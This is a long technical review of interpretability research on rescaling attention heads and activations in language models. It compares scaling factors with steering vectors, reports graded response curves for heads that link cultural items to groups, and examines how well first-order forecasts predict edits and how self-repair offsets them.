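With m = 0, these scores are average shortfalls in logits, added over the two dial settings. The steering vectors reverse the answers almost perfectly on prompts worded like the training prompts, while the scalars fall short by about 1 logit on the training prompts and 1.6 on new ones. With the same wording, the vectors lose only 0.06 logits between training and new prompts, compared with 0.58 for the scalars. The vectors show a clear sign of overfitting only when the wording changes, where they lose about 2 logits. Stoehr and colleagues suspect that steering vectors overfit because they have so many parameters.

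The table and the frontiers need not contradict each other. The frontiers show the best results from many training settings, while the table uses one setting for all three methods, which may have suited the scalars badly. A method can also make up half of a frontier without ever being the most effective, if it is often more faithful. The table still shows that a scalar edit does not always match a steering vector trained the same way.

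The scores under different wording are hard to interpret because the table doesn't include the unedited model. That model has the same logit difference d at both dial settings, so its penalty is |d|, the size of its initial preference. If that preference averaged around 2.7 logits on those prompts, the scalars made no improvement there, but if it averaged 6, they improved the scores considerably.

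Stoehr and colleagues also trained steering vectors five times on the same prompt. The vectors pointed in a different direction each time, but they changed the length of the activations more consistently. This is some evidence that strengthening and weakening existing activations is what matters on this task, and that many of the vectors' extra parameters are free to vary.

### A factor that depends on the activation

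Ordinary learned scalars belong to fixed token positions. If the sixth token of the training prompts is the false capital, the sixth factor will suit a false capital, and it will be wrong for a prompt in which that city comes ninth. To remove this restriction, Stoehr and colleagues compute each factor from the activation that it multiplies:

α = g · h/‖h‖.

Here g is a learned vector for each layer and type of block, shared by all token positions, and h/‖h‖ is the activation scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how far the activation points in the direction of g. Suppose g has length 3 and β is 1. An activation that points exactly along g gets α = 3 and becomes four times as long. One at right angles to g gets α = 0 and is unchanged. One that points the opposite way gets α = −3, so the edit reverses it and doubles its length. The vector g thus both detects relevant activations and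 sets the strength of the edit.

This version scores −0.11 on the training prompts, which closes about 95% of the gap between the fixed scalars and the steering vectors. It closes 88% of the gap on new prompts with the same wording. On prompts with different wording it scores −2.10, about the same as the vectors. It also works on prompts of different lengths, and training it on a mixture of tasks gave comparatively good results on each task. Using it at one site in each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers would require 48 vectors of 1,600 entries, or 76,800 parameters, regardless of prompt length.

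Like the fixed scalars, the activation-dependent version can only lengthen, shorten or reverse an activation, yet it nearly matches the steering vectors. The fixed scalars' weak results therefore can't be due mainly to their inability to point an activation in a new direction. They probably did poorly because they use the same factor at each position for every prompt, even though activations differ between prompts. The activation-dependent version's extra parameters may also have helped it.

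The drawback of activation-dependent scalars is that the same β can double an activation on one prompt and leave it unchanged on the next, whereas with ordinary scalars, β = 0.5 and α = 2 always double the activation at that location. Predicting even the size of the edit therefore requires running the model up to that point. Stoehr and colleagues tested this on short synthetic prompts and on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they leave larger models and longer, more realistic prompts to future work.

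## Graded scaling of heads that link cultural items to groups

Most of the experiments on conflicting facts report results only at the factor that worked best. Floro and Benedetto measured the response at eight factors from 0 to 3, which shows how it changes with the factor. They tested eight models: the base versions of Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which were trained only to predict text, and the instruct versions, which were also trained to follow instructions.

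### The questions

The study tested whether a model takes cultural background into account when a question calls for it. One question asks which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose for a talk on Feng Shui: (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American or (c) either. The expected answer is (a), but it changes to (c) if the topic is cryptocurrency trading.

The questions come from N4, one of eight question sets that *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced to test whether models recognise when differences between groups matter. Wang and colleagues produced N4's 1,000 cultural and 1,000 neutral questions by rewording 67 scenarios of each kind. The expected answers rest on an explicit value judgement that exploiting another culture is harmful when this deprives its members of a material advantage. A reader can reject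 this judgement and still accept the response curves, because they measure only how strongly a model links an item to a group.

### Matched prompts and the score

Floro and Benedetto built 847 pairs of prompts covering 66 cultural items. The two prompts in a pair differ in only one of the groups they name. For the Holi festival, the answer options in the matched prompt might be the Indian person, the Cambodian person or either. The mismatched prompt replaces the Indian person with someone from a group that has no connection to Holi. The related group appears at random as option (a) or (b), and option (c) is always equal treatment.

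The score for one prompt is

S = log[P(c) / (P(a) + P(b))],

which is positive when the model leans towards equal treatment and negative when it leans towards naming a group. Subtracting the mismatched score from the matched score shows how much the related group's presence matters. A general preference for the third option cancels out, provided that it adds the same amount to both scores. The size of the average difference is the association strength, which the researchers call binding strength.

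In the instruct version of Mistral-7B, S averages 2.98 on matched prompts and 6.43 on mismatched ones. The difference, 3.45, is the association strength. The odds of naming a group are thus about 31 times higher (e raised to 3.45) when the related group is present, although equal treatment is still the more likely answer at both averages. In the instruct version of Nemo, the averages are −1.93 and −1.02, so naming a group is the more likely answer at both. Its association strength is 0.91, which makes the odds of naming a group about 2.5 times higher when the related group is present. Association strength is 1.95 in Gemma and 0.98 in Llama, but only 0.04 to 0.19 in the base versions.

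S adds the two groups together, so it does not show which one the model favours. On matched prompts, the related group receives 60% to 74% of the two groups' combined probability in the instruct models and 51% to 55% in the base models.

### Finding the heads

Floro and Benedetto chose heads by where the heads attend, whereas researchers studying conflicting facts mostly chose them by their direct contributions to the logits. For every head, they measured the attention from each of the two groups' names to the cultural item, and the average of the two. They then trained a logistic regression on these values to tell matched prompts from mismatched ones, with a penalty that pushes the weights of most heads to zero. They trained it five times, holding out a different fifth of the items each time, and kept the heads selected in at least three of the five runs.

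This left two heads each in Llama and Nemo and three each in Mistral and Gemma, all between 20% and 38% of the way through the layers. The researchers found the heads in the instruct versions and edited the same ones in the base versions. The method can miss a head that spreads its attention widely but strongly affects the answer.

The edit described earlier rescales only the part of the head's output that depends on links from the related group's name to the item. The links run in this direction because the item comes first and a model can attend only to earlier text. A scaling factor of 0 blocks these links.

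### The response curves

The table gives the percentage change in association strength at each factor, relative to the unedited model.

| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, instruct | −23 | −9 | 0 | +8 | +9 |
| Gemma, instruct | −13 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +7 |
| Nemo, instruct | −12 | −6 | 0 | +8 | +11 |
| Llama, instruct | −16 | −5 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Mistral, base | −9 | −2 | 0 | +13 | +10 |
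| Gemma, base | −14 | −6 | 0 | +6 | +9 |
| Nemo, base | −17 | −11 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| Llama, base | −14 | −5 | 0 | +9 | +2 |

The association strengthens monotonically with the scaling factor in four models: the instruct versions of Mistral, Gemma and Nemo, and the base version of Gemma. In these models, blocking the links weakens the association by 12% to 23%, and factors of 2 and 3 strengthen it by 5% to 11%. In the base versions of Mistral and Nemo, the association levels off after a factor of 2 and then declines slightly. The reversal is clearer in both versions of Llama, and the association in the instruct version ends up 2% below its unedited value.

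In the instruct version of Mistral, the related group's presence therefore multiplies the odds of naming a group by about 14 at a scaling factor of 0, 31 at 1 and 43 at 3. In the base versions, the percentage changes correspond to tiny absolute changes. The 13% rise in Mistral's base version is a change of about 0.006 in a difference of log-odds, so the exact shape of that curve may not be meaningful.

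### Why removal does more than amplification

In the instruct version of Mistral, raising the factor from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, raising it from 1 to 2 adds 8, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 1. Most of the other curves also flatten as the factor rises. A straight line between the values at 0 and 1 predicts the value at 0.5 to within 3 points in all eight models. Extending that line to a factor of 2 gives an average error of 9 points, compared with 7 points from assuming that amplification has no effect.

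Log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, so the flattening doesn't come from a ceiling in the measure. Normalisation bends the curve, but probably only slightly, since a few links in two or three heads are likely to supply only a small part of the residual stream.

A more likely cause is that later components respond less to a signal stronger than any they normally receive. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found this pattern with a different edit, in models that judge whether statements are true. They varied one or two MLP neurons between their values for a statement and for its opposite, and the contributions of later components to the verdict changed almost linearly within this natural range. When they pushed the neurons far past the opposite value, the contributions levelled off. Similarly, factors from 0 to 1 keep a link's contribution between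 zero and its usual size, while factors of 2 and 3 take it beyond. The comparison is only an analogy, because they edited neurons rather than attention links.

Association strength is also the difference between the scores on two prompts. If amplification makes the model more likely to name a group on mismatched prompts too, both scores fall and the difference stops growing. The model's generated answers suggest that something like this happens at high scaling factors.

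### Generated answers

Floro and Benedetto applied the same edit to the instruct models as they answered the original N4 questions, with the most likely next token chosen at every step. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on cultural questions and then on neutral ones.

| Model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −4.5 / +0.1 | +2.6 / −0.4 | +2.4 / −0.8 | +3.1 / −2.2 |
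| Nemo | −2.2 / +0.1 | +1.6 / −0.6 | +2.2 / −0.6 | +4.2 / −2.2 |
| Llama | −3.5 / +1.2 | +1.3 / −1.0 | +1.3 / −1.7 | +2.2 / −5.0 |
| Gemma | −2.3 / +0.3 | +2.1 / −0.3 | +2.2 / −0.8 | +3.0 / −1.9 |

At factors of 2 and 3, Mistral, Nemo and Gemma gain 1.6 to 2.6 points on cultural questions and lose less than 1 point on neutral ones. At a factor of 5, the models name a group more often on neutral questions too. When the factor rises from 3 to 5, every model except Nemo loses more on neutral questions than it gains on cultural ones. Llama loses more than it gains at both 3 and 5.

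With 1,000 questions of each kind, 1 point is about 10 questions. Mistral's gains on cultural questions (+2.6, +2.4 and +3.1) do not rise at every step, but the dip is only about two questions. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the published changes have no error ranges and each scenario has about 15 reworded questions, so one or two scenarios could account for a gain of 2 or 3 points.

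These gains are far smaller than the 60 points from rescaling one head in Pythia-1.4B or the 46 points from amplifying two attention weights in GPT-2 small. One reason may be that the edited links account for only part of the association. Blocking them completely removes less than a quarter of it, though Floro and Benedetto regard this as a lower bound on the heads' involvement, partly because later layers may compensate.

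In the base models, scaling the heads by 2 or 3 changed accuracy on cultural questions by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Blocking the links in Mistral's base version raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Gemma's base version has one of the four monotonic curves, yet its accuracy did not change at a factor of 2. Even when the scores respond regularly to scaling, the change may be too small to alter many answers.

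### The explanation for Llama

Floro and Benedetto tested whether the heads help retrieve knowledge or apply it to a decision by replacing the scenarios with direct questions, such as which group is most associated with the Holi festival. The instruct models chose the related group on 84% to 93% of these questions, compared with 26% to 71% of the matched decision prompts. The models therefore usually encode the association but often don't use it in decisions.

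Blocking the links in Llama's instruct version weakened the association by 31% on the direct questions and by 16% on the decision prompts. The two effects were about equal in Mistral and Nemo, and in Gemma the effect on decisions was larger (13%, against 5%). The researchers suggest that Llama's heads mainly retrieve cultural knowledge, and that much of the decision about when to use it depends on other components that their search missed. Amplifying the heads would then supply more knowledge without improving that decision, so the model would name groups on neutral questions as well.

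The generated answers fit this account. At a factor of 3, Llama's association strength is slightly below normal, while its accuracy is 1.3 points higher on cultural questions and 1.7 points lower on neutral ones. This pattern would be expected if the edit made Llama more likely to name a group, whether or not doing so was appropriate.

The evidence that retrieval is the cause is weaker. Among the instruct models, only Llama has both the unusual balance and the reversed curve, so the two could coincide by chance. The base versions don't show a clear relationship. In Mistral's base version, blocking the links affects the direct questions nearly five times as much as the decisions. This balance is more lopsided than Llama's, but the curve reverses only slightly. Floro and Benedetto treat these ratios only as indicative, because a small association strength can inflate them.

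### Random heads, unrelated links and circularity

As a control, the researchers drew 100 random sets of heads in each instruct model, matching the chosen heads in number and layer, and blocked the same links in them. The association changed by between −0.2% and +0.2% on average, with a standard deviation of at most 1 point. Blocking the links in the chosen heads weakened the association by 12% to 23%, a larger effect than for any of the 400 random sets.

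This is strong evidence that the choice of heads mattered for blocking. The evidence is weaker for amplification, because there are no random-head curves for factors above 1. Many random heads may also have little attention from the group's name to the item, so blocking that link would remove almost nothing. A stricter test would draw random heads with equally strong links.

Another control used the chosen heads but blocked the links from the unrelated group to the item. In the instruct models, this strengthened the association by 5% to 6%. In the base models, the only statistically significant change was a similar rise in Gemma. The weakening therefore depends on which group's links the edit blocks, and is not a general result of disturbing these heads. Blocking the related group's links also shifted the choice between the two groups. In Mistral's instruct version, the related group's share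 of their combined probability fell from 74% to 66%.

Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that their design is circular, because they selected heads that distinguish matched from mismatched prompts and then tested them on the same distinction. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide to writing and reviewing papers, uses the term "double dipping" for the general problem of using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. This tends to exaggerate effects.

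In their defence, the researchers cite the random heads and the fact that their selection method never optimised for the contrast between related and unrelated links. It also helps that they selected heads by attention but tested them by their effect on the answer, since a head can attend to an item without influencing the output. The effect also appeared in the base models, which they did not use to select the heads. But they used the same cultural items throughout, so choosing heads on half the items and testing them on the other half would have been more convincing.

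Even a head that passes such a test may not carry information in a form that works in another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads whose removal impaired calculations with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the heads' activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying them from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338, so the activations were not specifically transferring addition. Floro and Benedetto recompute their edit from each prompt's own activations, which avoids this problem but leaves open whether their heads' output would have the same effect in another prompt.

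### A smooth average and a single prompt

The response curves are averages over 847 pairs, and the individual items differ widely. Dividing the square root of the number of items (66) by the published t-statistic gives an estimate of the standard deviation between items as a multiple of the average. For the unedited instruct models, this is between 1.2 and 1.5. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, then for about a fifth to a quarter of the items, the related group's presence makes the model no more likely, or even less likely, to name a group.

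The effect of the edit also varies. For the five pairs about Holi in Mistral's instruct version, blocking the links cut the association strength from 6.00 to 3.95, a fall of 34% compared with an average of 23%. A forecast for Holi based on the average curve would have had the right direction but underestimated the fall by about a third.

An average effect that rises steadily with the strength of an edit can become less informative about single cases. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) tests an attention edit on 50 driving scenes at strengths from 0 to 4. The average displacement of the planned path rose steadily to about 17 centimetres, but the displacement also varied more between scenes. Some paths hardly moved at intermediate strengths, and the largest sideways shift at full strength was about 140 centimetres.

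Steering vectors have the same problem. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that vectors that work on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Much higher strengths shifted the logit difference on almost all of these, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

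## Forecasting the effect before making the edit

The experiments described so far measured the effect of each scaling factor by running the edited model. Calculating the effect from the unedited model would take less compute, and it would be a stricter test of predictability than checking whether behaviour changes smoothly with the factor.

### The first-order forecast

Let M be a measure of the output, such as a logit difference, and let o be a component's output. Changing the factor from 1 to s adds (s − 1)·o to the residual stream. The gradient g gives the rate at which M changes with each entry of o, and one backward pass through the unedited model yields it for every component at once. If M kept changing at that rate, the edit would change it by

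(s − 1)·(g · o),

where g · o is the dot product. Attribution patching, the fast approximation of activation patching, uses the same calculation with a different edit. It replaces (s − 1)·o with the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. Most tests of first-order forecasts come from this related edit.

Direct logit attribution is close to a special case. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives that removing a head should raise the loss roughly in proportion to the head's direct contribution to the correct logit, if one ignores the paths through later layers.

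The earlier normalisation example shows where the forecast fails. There, a later component receives (4 + s)/√(16 + s²). At s = 1 this is 1.213, with a slope of 0.171, so the forecast change is 0.171·(s − 1). The third column adds a correction for curvature, ½(s − 1)²·(oᵀHo), where H, the Hessian matrix, describes how the gradient changes.

| Factor s | First-order forecast | With curvature | True change |
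|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.171 | −0.215 | −0.213 |
| 0.8 | −0.034 | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| 1.2 | +0.034 | +0.032 | +0.032 |
| 2 | +0.171 | +0.128 | +0.129 |
| 4 | +0.514 | +0.121 | +0.202 |
| 20 | +3.253 | −12.501 | −0.036 |

At scaling factors of 0.8 and 1.2, the first-order forecast is within about 5% of the true change. At 2 it is a third too high, at 4 it is two and a half times too high, and at 20 it has the wrong sign. Adding the curvature term almost removes the error at 0 and 2 but makes the forecast much worse at 20.

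### Errors for attention heads

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested first-order estimates for attention heads in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They replaced each head's activation with its value on an altered prompt and compared the estimated and actual changes in the correct token's log-probability. For the five heads with the largest effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task, and 42% to 69% on factual recall.

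The curvature term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, but on factual recall 36% to 66% remained. In the other, name completion in Pythia-410M, the term raised the error from 22% to 47%, an overshoot like the one at s = 20 in the table. Dividing the edit into five steps, with a new slope and curvature at each, brought the error down to 18%. Those steps require running the partly edited model, so this method no longer forecasts the effect from the unedited model alone.

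Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the edited component. For individual neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Inspecting a component in isolation is therefore a poor way to predict how curved its response will be.

They also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order forecast. For rescaling, this score is proportional to |s − 1|. In the normalisation example, it is 0.05 at s = 0.8 and 0.25 at s = 0, close to the actual relative errors. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

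With errors of this size, gradients are more useful for shortlisting components than for choosing a scaling factor. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* describes using gradients to pick out promising heads and then testing each one with a direct edit, because the relation between gradient and effect can be non-linear or even non-monotonic.

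A few exact measurements can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimated effect tends to recur across prompts of the same task. They measured the errors on some prompts and used them to correct the heads' estimated average effects on other prompts. On factual recall in two Qwen models, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. This might also work for rescaling, but the errors would have to be measured at the intended factor s, since they grow with |s − 1|.

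### Multiplying all attention by 0.8 or 1.2

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) forecast how rescaling itself would affect position bias, the tendency of a model's predictions to depend more on some positions in the text than on others, often the beginning and the end. They multiplied the output of every attention block at once by either 0.8 or 1.2. They measured each input token's influence by how strongly small changes to its input vector affect the probability of the predicted next token. After averaging over many texts, they calculated the share of total influence from the first 26 positions (the prefix) and from the last 26 (the recent tokens).

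Their theory treats each layer as a mixture. A share 1 − λ of the information at a position stays there, and attention replaces the remaining share λ with information from the positions it can see, in proportions given by a matrix A. Multiplying the mixtures for all layers gives the influence of every input position on the last one. The share λ depends on the scaling factor through

λ(s) = (‖r + s·a‖ + s·‖a‖ − ‖r‖) / (2‖r + s·a‖),

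where r is the residual stream entering the block, a is the attention block's output and ‖·‖ denotes length. If r has length 4 and a has length 1 and is perpendicular to it, λ is 0.108 at s = 0.8, 0.136 at s = 1 and 0.165 at s = 1.2. Such small differences compound. In 36 identical layers, the share that attention never replaces is (1 − λ)³⁶, which is 0.5% at s = 1 and 1.6% at s = 0.8.

Before making the edit, Herasimchyk and colleagues recorded r and a in every layer of the unmodified model and constructed an average matrix A for each layer. In BLOOM, MPT and Falcon, which encode position as a fixed penalty on distance, A contained only this penalty and the rule that tokens can attend only to earlier text. In the two Qwen models and SmolLM3, they built A from the measured contributions of the attention heads. They then changed λ according to the formula and held A fixed. For each model,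 they used the same 1,024 prompts and target tokens throughout. The calculation uses no measurements from an edited model and does not assume that the response is linear.

The table gives the change in the recent tokens' share of influence at a factor of 0.8, in percentage points.

| Model | Forecast | Measured | 95% interval of measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B1 | +8.44 | +2.31 | +1.99 to +2.62 |
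| MPT-7B | +8.92 | +1.61 | +0.46 to +2.81 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | +5.99 | +0.17 | −0.48 to +0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.30 | +2.21 | +1.07 to +3.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | +7.02 | +2.28 | +1.32 to +3.30 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +9.55 | +0.91 | +0.03 to +1.98 |

The forecasts for the prefix's share and the recent tokens' share both had the correct sign in all twelve settings (six models and two factors). For each share, the interval of the measured change includes zero in two settings.

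These 24 correct signs together test only one idea. In the formula, a smaller factor never raises λ, and the theory implies that a smaller λ moves influence towards recent tokens. The forecast direction is therefore the same in every model and requires no measurements. The measurements are used to forecast the size of the change, and those forecasts were poor. At a factor of 0.8, the average forecast for recent tokens was 7.5 points and the average measured change was 1.6. Assuming no change would have given an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the forecast. The forecasts also didn't indicate which models would respond most. SmolLM3 had the largest forecast and the second-smallest response.

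The prefix forecasts were closer but still generally overestimated the change. At 0.8, the forecast and measured changes were −1.21 and −0.74 points in BLOOM, −1.57 and −1.20 in Qwen2.5, and −2.65 and −1.09 in Qwen3. MPT at 1.2 was an exception, with a forecast of +1.08 and a measured change of +1.41.

Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the smaller real response to the later layers, which react to the edit, as in self-repair, and can offset part of it. The forecast leaves out these reactions because it keeps A as it was. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by measuring A again in the edited models. The fit to the unedited model is a poor guide to the accuracy of the forecast. Of these six models, Falcon had the closest match between calculated and measured influence before the edit, yet its response at 0.8 was only 3% of the forecast for recent tokens.

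The edit had a moderate effect on the output, and the models kept their most likely next token on 83% to 94% of prompts. Herasimchyk and colleagues avoided larger factors because the effect of applying the same factor in every layer compounds with depth. The study therefore supports forecasts of the direction of change for a small, uniform rescaling of all attention, but not forecasts for a single head or of which answer the model will choose.

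### Replacing the last state before the output

First-order forecasts are much more accurate when almost nothing comes after the edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, replaced the residual stream after the last block, at the last position, with the stream from a different input. This large edit changes the model's preference between two answers by exactly as much as replacing the whole input does. Only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it. In thirteen models, the median error of the first-order forecast was between 0.05% and 3.8% of the true effect.

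Part of this accuracy comes from taking the gradient halfway between the original and the replacement state, which cancels the main effect of curvature. In the normalisation example, the true change at s = 2 is +0.129. The slope at s = 1.5 gives a forecast of +0.128, and the slope at s = 1 gives +0.171. However, getting the midpoint slope for a head in an early layer would require running the model with half the edit in place.

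Tanyel and Ayvaz also calculated the effect with the gradient at the original state, as a forecast from the unedited model would. On test sets that included every pair of inputs in both directions, the error was about twice as large and had the opposite sign. Including both directions also cancels curvature, so errors could be larger for rescaling, where a change of factor from 1 to s is not paired with its reverse. The earlier shortcut for removing heads in GPT-2 small was off by about half, but it was cruder because it ignored the change in the normalisation's divisor.

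The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which caps its final logits by replacing each raw logit z with 30·tanh(z/30). This function is nearly linear around zero and flattens towards 30 and −30. The raw logits of the two answers typically had a magnitude of about 42, where the slope is only about a fifth of its value at zero. The median first-order error was 6.1% with the cap. Without it, the error was 3.3%, similar to that of the other large models. A forecast of log-odds in such a model has to account for the cap even if everything before it responds linearly.

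The approximation was less reliable inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz used it to calculate the largest effect that replacing the stream along any one direction could have at a given place. At 4,894 of 18,221 places in six small models, at least one direction found by training had a larger effect than this calculated maximum, mostly by changing how later heads attended. The accurate results therefore support forecasts for rescaling components in the last block, where the path to the output is equally short, but not for rescaling earlier heads. The study did not rescale anything itself.

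### More stable gradients for choosing neurons

Raw gradients can also be unreliable because they describe only the effect of very small changes to the current activation. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues tried a modified gradient in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026). They wanted the model to perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without seeing any examples. To do this, they added a fixed amount to each of a small set of neurons, meaning single entries of the attention heads' outputs before the output matrix. The starting amount was the average difference in the neuron's value between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none.

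The modified gradient follows rules from a method for tracing a model's output back to its inputs. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. It treats each activation function as multiplication by the function's current ratio of output to input. Where two activations are multiplied together, it halves the gradient to each. *RelP* (2025) had introduced this kind of gradient as a closer approximation to the effects of activation patching.

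To test the modified gradient, Ernst and colleagues used the raw and modified gradients to choose 64 neurons each, then searched for a single strength to apply to all 64. Averaged over three models and two types of task, accuracy was 64% with raw gradients and 67% with modified ones. The modified gradient helped in three of the six combinations and hurt in the other three. Recalculating the effects repeatedly while adjusting each neuron's strength raised the average to 92%.

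Even the sign of the modified forecast was sometimes wrong. In Llama 3.2 3B, some of the neurons sampled from the 16 with the largest forecast increases in the correct French word's logit lowered it instead. Pairs of neurons also interacted. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a model that copies its input into two activations and multiplies them. With an input of 2, the output is 4. Adding 1 before the copying raises the output by 5, and adding 1 to one of the copies raises it by 2. Making both edits raises it by 8, one more than the sum. Forecasts for several rescaled heads can also miss such interactions, even if the forecast for each head is exact.

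The paper reports how well the chosen neurons worked, but not how far the forecast effects were from the measured ones. Adding a fixed amount also differs from rescaling, which would add a different amount on each prompt. The results therefore support modified gradients as one way to find candidates for related edits, but don't show how accurately they forecast the effect of a given scaling factor.

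### A small linear model of the layers

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, forecast how the effect of an edit depends on the layer where it is made. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and ten datasets on subjects such as sentiment and toxicity. For each dataset, they found a direction that separates the two classes of text at each layer. The edit added this direction, scaled to a length of 0.1, to the last token's residual stream before one layer. They measured its effect as the change in the final state along the last layer's direction.

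They approximated each layer's response with a linear model of 32 dimensions instead of tracking every entry of the residual stream. They fitted these models around the unedited activations on one set of prompts, holding the activations at other positions fixed. They then multiplied the models together to forecast the effect of an edit at each layer, and measured the actual effects in the full model on other prompts. The average correlation between forecast and measured effects across layers was 0.68 in GPT-2, 0.74 in GPT-2-medium and 0.997 in GPT-2-large.

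The result for GPT-2-large is strong evidence that small edits can have a regular effect across many layers. But the correlation doesn't show that the forecast sizes were right, because it would be just as high if every forecast were double the actual effect. The comparison also averages out some curvature, because Nettasinghe and Joseph took half the difference between adding and subtracting the direction. Agreement remained high over a broad range of lengths, tested up to 0.5. The evidence that agreement improves with model size comes from three models in one family, and most of the improvement occurred between the two larger ones.

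The forecasts were also used to decide how to spread an edit over several layers. If an edit of strength u at layer k changes the outcome by hₖ·u, the edit that reaches a target change with the smallest sum of squared strengths makes each strength proportional to hₖ. Suppose two layers have effects of 3 and 1 per unit of strength and the target change is 1. Strengths of 0.3 and 0.1 reach the target with a sum of squares of 0.10. The sum is 0.125 with equal strengths of 0.25, and 1 when only the weaker layer is edited.

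In GPT-2-large, this allocation had the lowest total cost, or tied for the lowest, on every dataset and target. Equal strengths in all layers often had two to five times the total cost. The linear model determined only the proportions between layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph found the overall strength by trying different values in the full model until the outcome reached the target.

The same calculation could in principle start from (s − 1)·o, the change made by scaling a head's output o by s. But the experiments tested only fixed directions, and removing a head with a large output may be a much bigger edit than any of those tested. The results directly support forecasts for small steering vectors. They also suggest a method for forecasting the effect of rescaling, but it still needs to be tested.

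## Other components compensate, and roles change with the task

An edit to one component often changes the output by less than that component contributes, because later components respond to the edit. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct token. This is its direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. If later components add 0.7 in response to the head's removal, the logit falls by only 0.3:

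−1.0 + 0.7 = −0.3.

The change of −0.3 is the total effect of the removal, and the 0.7 is self-repair. A forecast based on the direct effect alone would be more than three times as large as the actual change.

Different mechanisms can produce these numbers. One is a counterweight, a later component that subtracts 0.7 for every 1.0 the head adds. Together they add 0.3 in the unedited model, and removing the head removes both contributions. Another is a backup head, which adds nothing while the first head works normally and adds 0.7 when the first head is removed. The table shows the change in the logit relative to the unedited model, assuming that the backup makes up 70% of any shortfall and does not respond to a surplus.

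| Scaling factor | No response | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 |

Removing the head has the same effect with a counterweight as with a backup, but doubling its output has more than three times as much effect with the backup. An ablation therefore can't show how much effect amplification will have. A backup of this kind can't explain the curves that Floro and Benedetto measured, because amplification had less effect than removal in most of them.

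In redundancy, other heads already carried the same information before the edit, and their outputs stay the same afterwards. For example, a later component may respond fully whenever at least one of two heads supplies a name, so the response disappears only when both are removed. Removing both would also have a large effect if one head were a backup for the other, so this test can't distinguish redundancy from repair. Checking whether the second head's output changes when the first is removed can distinguish them.

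### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the first detailed measurements of self-repair in a large model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the effect on the logit of the model's preferred token. They used direct logit attribution to measure the direct effect, and ran all later layers on the edited stream to measure the total effect.

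For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers might also depend on the missing output. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the preferred token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP blocks lowered the preferred token's logit in the unedited model, and lowered it less after the edit. Attention layer 20 resembles the backup in the example, and these MLP blocks resemble the counterweight.

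In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts and nearly all the compensation came from MLP blocks. For that layer, a fixed correction to the direct effect would have predicted the total effect quite well. In the early layers, the direct effect and the compensation were hardly related.

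Earlier work had suggested that backup behaviour results from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. It remains unclear why a model would develop protection against damage that never occurs in normal use.

### Single heads and the part played by normalisation

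Removing a whole attention layer is a much larger edit than rescaling one head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore replaced the outputs of single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They averaged the results for each head over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average.

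The compensation also varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the observed change had no clear relationship to the direct effect, so a fixed correction like the one that would have worked for layer 23 in Chinchilla would fail.

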